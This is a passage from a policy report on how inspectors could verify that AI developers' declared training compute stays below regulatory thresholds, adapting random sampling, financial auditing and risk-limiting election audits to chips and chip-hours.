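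Training jobs are convenient to sample because the cluster's scheduling software already keeps a list of them. The inspector can pick a job at random and compare its declared compute with the logs, or have part of it run again. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests re-running random segments of training to check that the results approximately match those claimed. But the developer produces the list and can leave jobs off it.

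When the inspector samples chips, the manifest is an inventory, and a chip that ran an undeclared job still appears in it. The inspector can instead sample chip-hours, each of which is one hour of one chip's use. The hypothetical developer's 10,000 chips provided 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. For each chip-hour sampled, the inspector can ask what the chip was doing at that time, and the answer has to be consistent with a declared job or idle time.

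For incident reports, the natural unit to sample is a transcript of an AI session. Serious incidents are rare, however, and if one session in a million contained one, the inspector would need to read about 2.3 million randomly drawn transcripts for a 90% chance of finding at least one incident. Random sampling is better for measuring how often a common fault occurs than for finding rare incidents.

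Inspectors can also draw pieces of the computation itself. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system for this called AFTUNE. It is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, meaning to train an existing model further, but who never get to see the model's inner workings. It works as follows:

1. The cloud company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps.
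2. During training, it computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends the fingerprints to the customer.
3. The customer then draws some blocks at random.
4. A protected part of the company's hardware, which the company cannot tamper with, repeats the computation in those blocks and compares the results with the record.

If the company altered 100 of 1,000 blocks, a random sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one altered block, because the detection formula puts the chance that all ten miss at about 0.9^10, or 35%. The formula holds only if the company cannot predict which blocks will be drawn, so the customer should pick them after receiving the fingerprints.

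AFTUNE also shows that the chance of detection depends on the size of the blocks being sampled. In one test case, the cloud company had replaced 75% of the layers in Llama-3.1-8B, and the customer checked 20% of the blocks. The chance of detection was 80% with blocks of four layers and 95% with blocks of two, because the same tampering affected more blocks when they were smaller. Smaller blocks also slowed training more. Training the same model took 21% longer with blocks of four layers and eight steps, and 36% longer with blocks of two layers and four steps.

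That is a lot of extra time for a frontier training run, and the largest language model in the tests had only 14 billion parameters. AFTUNE also guards against cloud companies that do less work than they charge for, and a 5% sample had a 99% chance of catching one that skipped half of the training steps. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold instead has a reason to declare less work than it does. Re-running blocks from its declared training would show that the declared work took place, but would not reveal a second run.

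### Shavit's formula for inspecting chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how many chips an inspector would have to examine to catch a large training run that broke the rules. Under the proposal, software built into each chip would save a fingerprint, at random times, of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would have to match every fingerprint to the records of a training run, and a single chip with a fingerprint from the forbidden run would be enough to expose that run. Someone with unlimited access to a chip could disable this software, so inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

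With the letters changed to fit the detection formula, the number of chips to inspect in each round is

*n* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)] × *R*/*T*

where

*q* = (*H*/*aTN*) × (1 − e^(−*fR*))

The parts have these meanings:

- ***H*/*aT*** is the smallest number of chips that could carry out the run. *H* is the size of the run in FLOP, *a* is how many operations one chip can perform in a day, and *T* is the length of the run in days.
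- ***H*/*aTN*** is the share of the developer's *N* chips that took part. It corresponds to *k*/*N* in the detection formula.
- **1 − e^(−*fR*)** is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint between two rounds of inspection. The chip saves *f* fingerprints a day on average, and the rounds are *R* days apart.
- ***q*** is therefore the chance that a randomly drawn chip exposes the run.
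- **log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)** is the number of draws needed for a detection probability of *p*. It is the simpler detection formula solved for *n*.
- ***R*/*T*** spreads the draws over all the rounds that take place while the run lasts.

Shavit's table covers several sizes of run. Two of its rows are close to the thresholds in current law:

| Size of run | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | Inspections a year with 10 million chips |
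|---|---|---|
| 9.9×10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27×10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

The figures are for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. They assume that each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average and that the chips are Nvidia H100s working at their full 10^15 operations per second. A run of 9.9×10^24 FLOP needs about 3,800 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of a stock of 100,000. About 95% of those chips would hold a fingerprint, so *q* is 3.6% and the inspector must draw a little over 60 chips a month.

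The larger run is easier to catch because it occupies almost half of the 100,000 chips. The table lists 60 inspections a year for this run, but the formula itself gives about 45. The table's figure is higher because it comes from an approximation that is accurate only when a run occupies a small share of the chips.

The assumption that chips run at full speed favours the developer. No real training run achieves this, and a developer that gets 40% of full speed needs two and a half times as many chips, which makes it easier to catch. Other assumptions favour the inspector. A fingerprint from the first *H* operations doesn't show whether the developer continued past them, so Shavit guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2*H*. To be confident of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspector would have to set *H* at half that and carry out about 1,500 inspections a year for 100,000 chips.

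Newer, faster chips also require more inspections. If a chip is three times as fast, a developer needs a third as many for the same run, so an inspector has to examine about three times as many to find one that was used in it. Shavit's global estimate allows for this by assuming ten million chips of that speed, more than five times the global stock in 2022. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate treats all the world's chips as one stock because a run divided among several owners is harder to find by checking only one owner's chips.

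*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics: random audits of a chip register would probably suffice, because a data centre capable of a frontier run needs so many chips. This argument fails for small diversions. If one chip is missing from a register of a million, an inspector has to check 950,000 chips at random for a 95% chance of noticing.

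Visiting whole sites is more efficient. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (2026), from the think tank IAPS, estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips, scheduled to account for how many chips each site holds, would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. That is about 420 visits per million chips over the six months. On each visit, the auditor would count the servers and look closely at only a few.

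Inspectors may not need to travel. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would hardly burden the owners, since data centres already replace chips that fail, about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. But at Shavit's rate for a run just under 10^25 FLOP, an owner of 100,000 chips would have to hand over 771 a year, compared with the roughly 450 it would replace anyway. For a run above 10^26 FLOP, the 60 inspections would be a small addition.

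### Sampling in proportion to size

Financial auditors often give large items a greater chance of selection because large items can contain large errors. The usual method is monetary-unit sampling, in which the sampling unit is a single dollar of the recorded total. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, traces the method to Kenneth Stringer, who developed it at an accounting firm and presented it to statisticians in 1963.

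The auditor lines up all the items in an account and picks dollars at equal intervals along the line. To draw 20 dollars from an account of $2 million, the auditor picks one dollar in every $100,000 and examines the items that contain those dollars. A $50,000 invoice has a 50% chance of being examined, and any invoice of $100,000 or more is certain to be. If a customer's $10,000 debt appears in the books as $100,000, the error makes the item ten times as likely to be selected. This is useful when the auditor mainly worries that a company has overstated its assets.

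The method assumes that errors are overstatements. It does much worse with understatements, because an item recorded as smaller than it is becomes less likely to be drawn, and an item recorded at zero is never drawn. The chapter reports that errors in accounts payable (what a company owes its suppliers) tend to be understatements. Compute reports are likely to err in the same direction.

If a regulator adapted the method to sample declared operations, the more a developer understated a job, the less likely the regulator would be to examine it. Suppose the regulator draws 20 operations at equal intervals from a declared total of 8×10^24 FLOP, one in every 4×10^23. If a developer honestly declares a job of 10^24 FLOP, the regulator is certain to examine it. If the developer declares the job at 10^23, the chance falls to 25%, and if it omits the job, the chance is zero.

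Giving every declared job an equal chance of selection would be better, because understating a job would then not affect that chance. Jobs omitted from the declaration still could not be selected.

### Sampling from a record the developer did not write

To test for understatement, financial auditors sample records that are independent of the accounts. The PCAOB warns that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and should sample a source that includes them. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor samples payments the company made after the accounts closed and checks whether the debt behind each payment appears in the accounts. To find unrecorded sales, the auditor starts from shipping documents and checks them against the recorded sales.

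For compute, the inspector would start by picking a chip and an hour, check with an independent source whether the chip was busy, and ask which declared job it was working on. If no declared job accounts for that hour, the developer has to explain what the chip was doing. If one does, the inspector recounts the compute for that job. Larger jobs take up more busy hours, so this method is more likely to select them, based on their true size, whatever size the developer declared.

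The invented developer could have hidden 2×10^24 FLOP in three ways. If its chips worked at a steady speed, these are the draws needed for a 90% chance of hitting a misreported job:

| What the developer did | Draws from its own job list | Draws from busy chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Left 250 jobs off the list | No number is enough | 11 |
| Declared 250 jobs at half their true size | 8 | 5 |
| Declared every job 20% too low | 1 | 1 |

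In the last case, every job the inspector samples is misreported, but the inspector can tell only if the check is precise enough to detect a 20% shortfall.

The approach depends on having a record that the developer cannot rewrite. Three candidates are bills, power measurements and chip inventories.

Bills are easiest to obtain when the developer rents its chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit in which the cloud company makes a hardware-based estimate of the compute each customer used, adds it up across the customer's jobs, and compares the total with the hours it billed. They consider the method new and moderately effective, and note that a customer could divide its work among several cloud companies. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bills, and it controls the equivalent internal records.

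Power measurements can cover chips that the developer owns. Baker and colleagues propose using sensors outside the chips to record the chips' power draw. Undeclared work would either raise power use above what the declared jobs require or slow those jobs down. The method needs equipment that the developer cannot interfere with.

**Chip inventories** can draw on sales and export records supplied by other companies, but they also have gaps. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS knows cumulative shipments but not what is at each site now. Epoch AI counted allegations that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations are unproven, and the true number could be higher or lower. That many chips, in one place and running at 40% of their top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days, and a sample from the official inventory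 would never include them.

An inspector can also be fooled by a chip that is on the list. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved putting dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of the missing machines during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should both read the equipment's label and confirm that the equipment works.

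With a reliable inventory, the authority could also ask the developer to account for all of its capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that issue receipts for their work, so that a developer can show that its declared jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. The invented developer would struggle to do that, because its declared jobs account for only 31% of its chips' top speed.

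A developer may report fewer operations than its chips performed without hiding anything. Chips often repeat operations during training because recomputing results takes less memory than storing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5×10^25. An inspector who calculated the total from the chips' activity would find 5×10^24 operations missing from the report, two and a half times the invented developer's margin.

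## Risk-limiting audits and their use on compute records

A random sample can reveal errors without showing whether they are large enough to matter. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) point out in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* that an audit of more than a modest number of hand-marked ballots will almost certainly find one that a person reads differently from the scanner. If a single discrepancy required a full count, officials would recount nearly every election they audited, but an audit that only recorded discrepancies could never correct a wrong result.

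In a risk-limiting audit, auditors keep drawing ballots until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If that evidence never comes, they count every ballot. The statistician Philip Stark first described such audits in 2008, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026). Hall and colleagues, including Stark, tried the method in 2008 in four elections in three California counties. The method could also work for compute, but only with better records than most authorities can now get.

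### What the risk limit means

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full count when the reported result is wrong. A result is wrong if an accurate count of all the ballots would show a different winner. The limit applies whatever the cause, including fraud, software bugs and honest mistakes.

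A 10% risk limit means that if the first count named the wrong winner, the audit has at most a 10% chance of letting that result stand. This differs from the chance that a final result is wrong, which also depends on how often first counts are wrong. Suppose officials audit 1,000 elections at that limit, and the first count named the wrong winner in ten of them. On average, the audits will lead to a full count in at least nine of the ten. They cannot make the other 990 results wrong, because only a full count can change a result, so on average at most about one final result in 1,000 is wrong. If the first count had been wrong in 500 elections, up to 50 wrong results would stand on average at the same risk limit.

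The risk limit also applies only to who won. An audit can correctly confirm the winner even if the count was off by hundreds of votes, as long as the margin was large enough. Similarly, a compute audit could confirm that a developer stayed below 10^25 FLOP without confirming that it used exactly 8×10^24.

### Ballot-polling audits

In a ballot-polling audit, officials look only at the paper ballots and need nothing from the voting machines except the reported result. Lindeman and Stark give a version with a 10% risk limit, for races in which the winner has more than half of the valid votes:

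1. Take the winner's reported share, *s*, and subtract a small allowance, *t*, that still leaves more than 50%. Set a running statistic, *T*, to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random. If it has no valid vote, draw again.
3. If the vote is for the winner, multiply *T* by 2(*s* − *t*). If it is for anyone else, multiply *T* by 2(1 − (*s* − *t*)).
4. If *T* is above 9.9, stop and accept the result. If *T* is below 0.011, count every ballot. Otherwise, draw another ballot.

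Suppose the winner reportedly has 60% of the vote and the allowance is 1%. Each vote for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.18, and each vote for someone else multiplies it by 0.82. If the first 14 ballots are all for the winner, *T* reaches 1.18^14, or 10.15, and the audit ends. A real sample will usually include votes for the loser, each of which cancels slightly more than one vote for the winner. On average, the audit takes 120 ballots.

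The method works because *T* does not grow on average when the reported result is wrong. In an exact tie, each drawn ballot is equally likely to multiply *T* by 1.18 or 0.82, which average 1. If the reported winner actually lost, the average is below 1. Because *T* starts at 1, it then has only about a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 9.9, however many ballots the auditors draw. They can therefore check *T* after every ballot, whereas repeated checks would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

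Audits of close races need far more ballots. The average sample is 480 ballots when the winner's true share is 55%, and 3,860 when it is 52%. The size of the electorate hardly affects the sample size. In California's 2008 presidential election, voters cast 13.7 million ballots and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that a sample of about 97 ballots could have confirmed his victory.

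### Comparison audits

A comparison audit needs fewer ballots but more data, because the auditors must know how the voting system read every ballot. They first check that these readings add up to the reported totals. Then they draw ballots at random, read them by hand and compare their readings with the system's.

An overstatement is an error that made the winner's lead look larger than it was. If the machine missed a vote for the loser, it overstated the lead by one vote. If it counted a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, it overstated the lead by two, which is the most that one ballot can contribute. An understatement is an error that made the lead look smaller than it was.

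The sample size depends on the diluted margin, *m*, which is the winner's lead divided by all the ballots cast, including those without a valid vote. At a 10% risk limit, the auditors can stop after *n* ballots if

*n* ≥ [4.8 + 1.4(*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂)] / *m*

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements in the sample, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the same counts for understatements. If there are no errors, the rule reduces to *n* ≥ 4.8/*m*.

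The 4.8 comes mostly from the rule of thumb for a 90% chance of detection, 2.3 divided by the share of wrong units. Because a ballot can overstate the lead by two votes, a lead of 5% could be false if only 2.5% of the ballots were wrong. That doubles the 2.3 to 4.6. A safety factor of about 1.04 then raises it to 4.8. Without that factor, a single two-vote overstatement would force a full count.

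In Lindeman and Stark's example, voters cast 10,000 ballots, 4,000 for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The diluted margin is 5%, so the auditors can stop after 96 ballots without errors. These are the requirements at other margins, with the last column worked out from the rule:

| Diluted margin | No errors | One one-vote overstatement | One two-vote overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 31 | 59 |
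| 10% | 48 | 62 | 118 |
| 5% | 96 | 124 | 236 |
| 1% | 480 | 620 | 1,180 |
| 0.2% | 2,400 | 3,100 | 5,900 |

If auditors keep finding overstatements in the sample, the required sample size may grow faster than they can draw ballots, in which case they end up counting every ballot. They can also stop sampling at any point and go straight to the full count.

For a risk-limiting audit of the 2011 mayoral election in Merced, California, a doctoral student wrote software to read scanned images of all 7,120 ballots, because the county's voting system could not report how it had read each one. The county posted his readings online before the audit so that nobody could change them later. Four people each supplied two digits of a random seed that determined which ballots to draw. All 198 ballots in the sample matched the student's readings, which confirmed the winner at a 10% risk limit.

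### Sampling ballots when only subtotals exist

Many voting systems, like Merced's, report subtotals for each precinct but no reading that auditors can link to a particular ballot. Auditors traditionally handle this by sampling whole precincts and counting every ballot in them, which takes a lot of work.

Stark, in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (2023), offers a shortcut called ONEAudit, in which auditors assign every ballot in a precinct the precinct's average vote. If a precinct reported 900 votes for Alice and 100 for Bob, they record each of its 1,000 ballots as a net 0.8 of a vote for Alice. Almost all these invented records are wrong, but they add up to the reported subtotal, so the total overstatement is the same as with the machine's real readings. The auditors can then draw single ballots and compare them with the averages.

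The savings can be very large. The table gives Stark's expected sample sizes at a 5% risk limit, if the reported results are accurate, with the number of ballots that officials actually examined in audits that were not risk-limiting:

| Election | Officials examined | Drawing whole precincts or batches | ONEAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president in California, 2020 | about 178,000 | 26,700 | 70 |
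| Georgia secretary of state, 2022 | more than 231,000 | 103,300 | 1,380 |

Most of the saving comes from drawing single ballots. Simple ballot polling would have needed 72 ballots in California and 700 in Georgia. The Georgia figure is lower than ONEAudit's, though Stark expects a better-tuned test to bring ONEAudit's down to 700 or below. ONEAudit works best when the ballots within each precinct are nearly alike. In an example with 20,000 ballots, half of them without individual machine readings, it needed about 800 ballots when the precincts without readings split 90 to 10, and 170 when they split 99 to 1. Ballot polling needed 2,300 in both cases.

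### How the method improves on a margin trigger

Like an automatic recount, a risk-limiting audit requires the most work in the closest races. According to Stark, the sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the margin in a comparison audit, and to the square of the margin in a ballot-polling audit. Halving the margin therefore roughly doubles the number of ballots needed in a comparison audit and quadruples it in a ballot-polling audit.

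Margin-triggered recounts and risk-limiting audits differ most when the margin is wide. An apparent 20-point win never triggers a recount, but a comparison audit still requires checking 24 ballots. This small sample is enough because only a very large error could produce a false lead of that size. The audit tests for such errors, whereas relying on a margin trigger means assuming they never happen.

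The audit must also end in either strong evidence that the reported result is right or a full count. Hall and colleagues found that the usual state law required officials to count a fixed share of precincts and then stop, whatever the count showed. They knew of no American law, enacted or proposed, that guaranteed a minimum chance of a full count when the result was wrong.

### A risk-limiting audit of chip-hours

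The following adaptation to compute is new to this report. The reported result is that a developer's total compute does not exceed 10^25 FLOP, and it is wrong if the true total does. For the hypothetical developer that declared 8×10^24 FLOP, the margin is 2×10^24 FLOP.

A training job would be a poor sampling unit because there is no fixed limit on how much compute a false entry for one job could hide. A single entry could conceal the whole margin, whereas an error on one ballot can change an election margin by at most two votes. Precincts pose a similar problem in election audits. New Jersey's audit law lets auditors assume that no more than 20% of a precinct's votes went to the wrong candidate, but Hall and colleagues stress that such a limit is only an assumption.

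A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most 3.6×10^18 operations in an hour, so falsifying the record of one chip-hour can hide no more than that. To hide 2×10^24 FLOP, the invented developer would have to falsify the record for at least 556,000 of its 7.2 million chip-hours, or 7.7%. It would have to falsify more if the chips ran at a more realistic speed, below their maximum.

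The inspector draws chip-hours at random and checks whether each chip did only what the record says it did. If the result is wrong, each draw has at least a 7.7% chance of hitting a false record. The chance that 29 draws all miss is less than 10%, so 29 clean checks are enough for a 10% risk limit. In general, the number of clean checks needed is

*n* ≥ log *α* / log(1 − *M*/*cN*)

Here *α* is the risk limit, *M* is the margin in FLOP, *c* is the most operations a chip can perform in an hour, and *N* is the number of chip-hours. The fraction *M*/*cN* corresponds to the diluted margin in an election. With the same chips and dates, other declarations would require these numbers of checks:

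| Declared total | Margin | Smallest share of false chip-hours | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8×10^24 FLOP | 2×10^23 | 0.77% | 298 |
| 9.5×10^24 FLOP | 5×10^23 | 1.9% | 119 |
| 8×10^24 FLOP | 2×10^24 | 7.7% | 29 |
| 5×10^24 FLOP | 5×10^24 | 19% | 11 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 9×10^24 | 35% | 6 |

Declaring less compute reduces the number of checks, but it does not help a dishonest developer. The developer that used 2×10^25 FLOP and avoided the margin trigger by declaring 5×10^24 would face 23 checks if it had 20,000 of these chips for 30 days. At least 29% of its chip-hours would have false records, so its chance of passing every check would be about one in 2,600.

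With only 29 checks, the inspector would have to order a full count after a single failure. To allow for occasional honest mistakes, the inspector can use a running statistic like the one in ballot polling. Suppose the inspector expects about 1% of an honest developer's checks to fail. The statistic starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 0.99/0.923, or about 1.073, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.077, or about 0.13. The audit stops when the statistic reaches 10, which takes 33 checks if none fails and 63 if one does. A run of failures would push the statistic towards zero and lead to a full count.

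This version counts a small discrepancy as heavily as a large one. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) develops election audits that work the same way, recording only whether the two readings of a ballot match. These audits are simpler, and they need only slightly larger samples when mismatches are rare and the auditors know the margin accurately.

The inspector has to set the cap on each chip-hour according to the number format that hidden work could have used. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the hidden work could have used 8-bit numbers, the cap doubles and the hypothetical developer needs 59 clean checks.

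The number of chips matters more. A hidden run could take place on any chip the developer controls, so the manifest has to cover them all, including the hours they spent serving customers or sitting idle. A developer with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. It could hide 2×10^24 FLOP in 0.063% of them, and the inspector would need about 3,630 clean checks. This is within the range of hundreds to thousands of checks per audit period that Cankaya considers useful in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026).

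If the developer keeps totals only for whole jobs, the inspector could adapt ONEAudit's method by assigning each chip-hour the average for its job. This should work best for long training runs, where chips tend to run at a steady pace. The inspector would still need a way to measure what each chip did in the sampled chip-hours.

### A complete manifest

The calculation covers only chip-hours on the manifest. About 1,900 unlisted chips, running at 40% of top speed for the same month, could perform the missing 2×10^24 FLOP.

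Election officials check their manifests against outside figures. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes, recommends checking that the number of ballots sent to a polling place equals the number that came back voted, spoiled or unused. Lindeman and Stark also advise counting the ballots in each batch that auditors sample from. An inspector could similarly compare the number of chips delivered to a developer with the number it has installed, stored, resold or thrown away, and count the servers in any rack that contains a sampled chip.

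In 2026, parts of such a manifest exist, mainly in cloud companies' billing records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that these companies report each customer's total compute to the American export control agency twice a year, perhaps only for large customers in high-risk countries. Neither the EU nor California requires developers that own their data centres to file a complete inventory of their chips.

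### A trustworthy trail

Auditors also need something reliable to check the record against. In an election, they use the paper ballots, provided officials have kept them complete and intact. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence of this, a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater". A compute audit has the same weakness if it compares a developer's declaration with logs the developer could have edited.

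Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a better audit trail, designed for rival governments that do not trust each other. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute cryptographic fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, while the developer keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility inside the data centre. If the data is missing or does not match, the developer fails the check. The evidence can show which hardware did each piece of work and when, which an audit of chip-hours would need.

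Some of the technology is already in use elsewhere. Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to capture traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for AI clusters in which processors from different parties check each other's fingerprints. But Cankaya knows of no commercial device that computes the fingerprints fast enough with the simple, fixed circuits the design needs.

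Training is also harder to monitor than inference (running a finished model). For inference, the devices can surround a few hundred chips at a time. A large training run may involve a whole cluster, so the devices would have to surround the entire cluster or tap the much busier links inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing everything from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

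Some current chips can prove that nobody has tampered with the software they are running, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Anthropic has promised a prototype that would prove which model produced an output, but not how much compute was used to train that model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that it should be possible to verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, if governments make a serious effort to build and install the necessary hardware. For now, an authority would have to rely mostly on bills from cloud companies and on developers' own logs.

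### A decisive check of each unit

A person can usually tell what a ballot shows by looking at it and applying rules that officials set before the audit. To check a chip-hour, an inspector has to establish that the chip did the declared work and nothing else. Re-running the work can help show that the chip did it, and physical sensors can help show that the chip did nothing else, but neither method is ready for routine use on training runs. The engineering company Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for re-running AI work.

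Checks on inference are more developed. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to produce about 11,000 cryptographic proofs a day, each showing that a declared model produced a given answer. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. That estimate is for a model with 13 billion parameters. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

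A failed check can also be hard to interpret. If re-running the work gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration, but Cankaya notes that it could just as easily be a software fault or a cosmic ray. The inspector can protect the risk limit by counting every unexplained mismatch as a failure, but honest developers may then fail because the checks are unreliable. If 1% of honest checks fail, a developer that faces 29 checks has a 25% chance of at least one failure, and one that faces 298 has a 95% chance.

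The running statistic reduces this problem but cannot remove it. If more than 7.7% of the invented developer's checks fail for innocent reasons, the inspector cannot distinguish its records from those of a developer hiding the whole margin, and the audit will tend towards a full count. With a margin of 2×10^23 FLOP, this happens once the failure rate exceeds 0.77%.

### Authority to order a full count

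The risk limit also depends on someone being able to order and carry out a full count. The European Commission comes closest to having that power. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that these requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright.

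The Office can escalate from such requests to an evaluation under Article 92, but the law sets no risk limit or standard of evidence that would require it to do so. The Office must also consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before it starts an evaluation (European Commission, *Article 92*).

An evaluation would not necessarily include the chips that trained the model. The Commission's rules on how it carries out evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft allowed the Commission to request access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure that hosts it. However, a developer may train a model in one data centre and host it in another. A full count would require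 the records of every chip on the manifest, and neither Article 92 nor the draft clearly provides access to them.

The evaluation unit also had only 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It could perhaps manage 29 checks, or even 298, but it would need automation to examine 7.2 million chip-hours. Re-running all of the work would take another 8×10^24 FLOP, the total the developer declared.

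A law could avoid that expense by requiring the developer to account for all its chip-hours by a deadline if a sample left the result in doubt. If the developer failed to do so, the authority would treat the model as above the threshold. Unlike a full count of ballots, this could lead to a wrong result for an honest developer with poor records, but it would give developers a strong reason to keep good ones.

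## How large a discrepancy counts as an error

A risk-limiting audit of chip-hours requires a pass or fail result from each check. But even an honest developer's declared figure will almost never exactly match the measured compute, so the inspector has to accept gaps up to some limit, called the tolerance. If the tolerance is too wide, real errors get through, and if it is too narrow, honest developers fail.

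### False alarms and misses

Suppose an inspector measures the compute of individual training jobs, and the measurements of honestly declared jobs scatter around the declared figures with a standard deviation of 10%. The invented developer declared each job at 8×10^21 FLOP. If each job really took 10^22, the measurements will average 25% more than it declared. With normally distributed scatter, the inspector has these options:

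| Tolerance above the declared figure | Chance that an honest job fails | Chance of at least one failure in 29 honest jobs | Chance that an understated job passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 99% | 7% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 49% | 31% |
| 30% | 0.13% | 4% | 69% |

No tolerance in the table keeps both false alarms and missed understatements rare. More precise measurement would help more than a better choice of tolerance. With a standard deviation of 5% and a tolerance of 15%, about one honest job in 740 would fail, and only 2.3% of the understated ones would pass.

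The right tolerance also depends on what happens when a report fails the check. If the inspector only asks for more records, false alarms do little harm and the tolerance can be narrow. If a failure leads to a fine or a public accusation, the tolerance should be much wider. An authority can use a separate tolerance for each response, as long as it sets them before it sees the measurements. Otherwise it could adjust them to get the answer it wanted.

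### Two estimates of the same training run

The hardware-based estimate of training compute is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training time in seconds, *H* is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and *U* is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips achieved. The invented developer ran 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, at 31% of a top speed of 10^15. That gives 10^4 × 2.59×10^6 × 10^15 × 0.31, or about 8×10^24 FLOP.

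The parameter-based estimate is

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the invented developer's model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 13.3 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^11 × 1.33×10^13, which is also about 8×10^24 FLOP.

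Real estimates seldom agree so well. The main weakness of the hardware-based method is utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put between 20% and 60% for most language models. An inspector who knew only the invented developer's chips and dates could therefore get anything from 5.2×10^24 to 1.6×10^25 FLOP. The parameter-based formula leaves out some operations that become more numerous as the training texts get longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06×10^25.

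Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, less than the factor of two that can separate honest estimates. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

That leaves a wide gap between a factor of two and a factor of ten. Suppose a developer's parameter-based estimate is 5×10^24 FLOP and its hardware-based estimate is 2×10^25. They differ by a factor of four, which is too large for ordinary disagreement but far too small to count as evidence under the tenfold test, even though the two figures are on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. A sensible authority would start asking questions at a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could then request a detailed justification of each estimate, including the numbers used.

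They also propose that the authority average the two estimates to decide whether a model is over the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean (the square root of the product) in the body of their study, but an annex recommends the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower when the estimates differ. If the estimates are 8.5×10^24 and 1.19×10^25 FLOP, a typical gap of 1.4, the geometric mean is just above a threshold of 10^25, while the harmonic mean is below it at 9.9×10^24. A regulator would need to choose one before any developer reported.

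### The EU's 30% error margin

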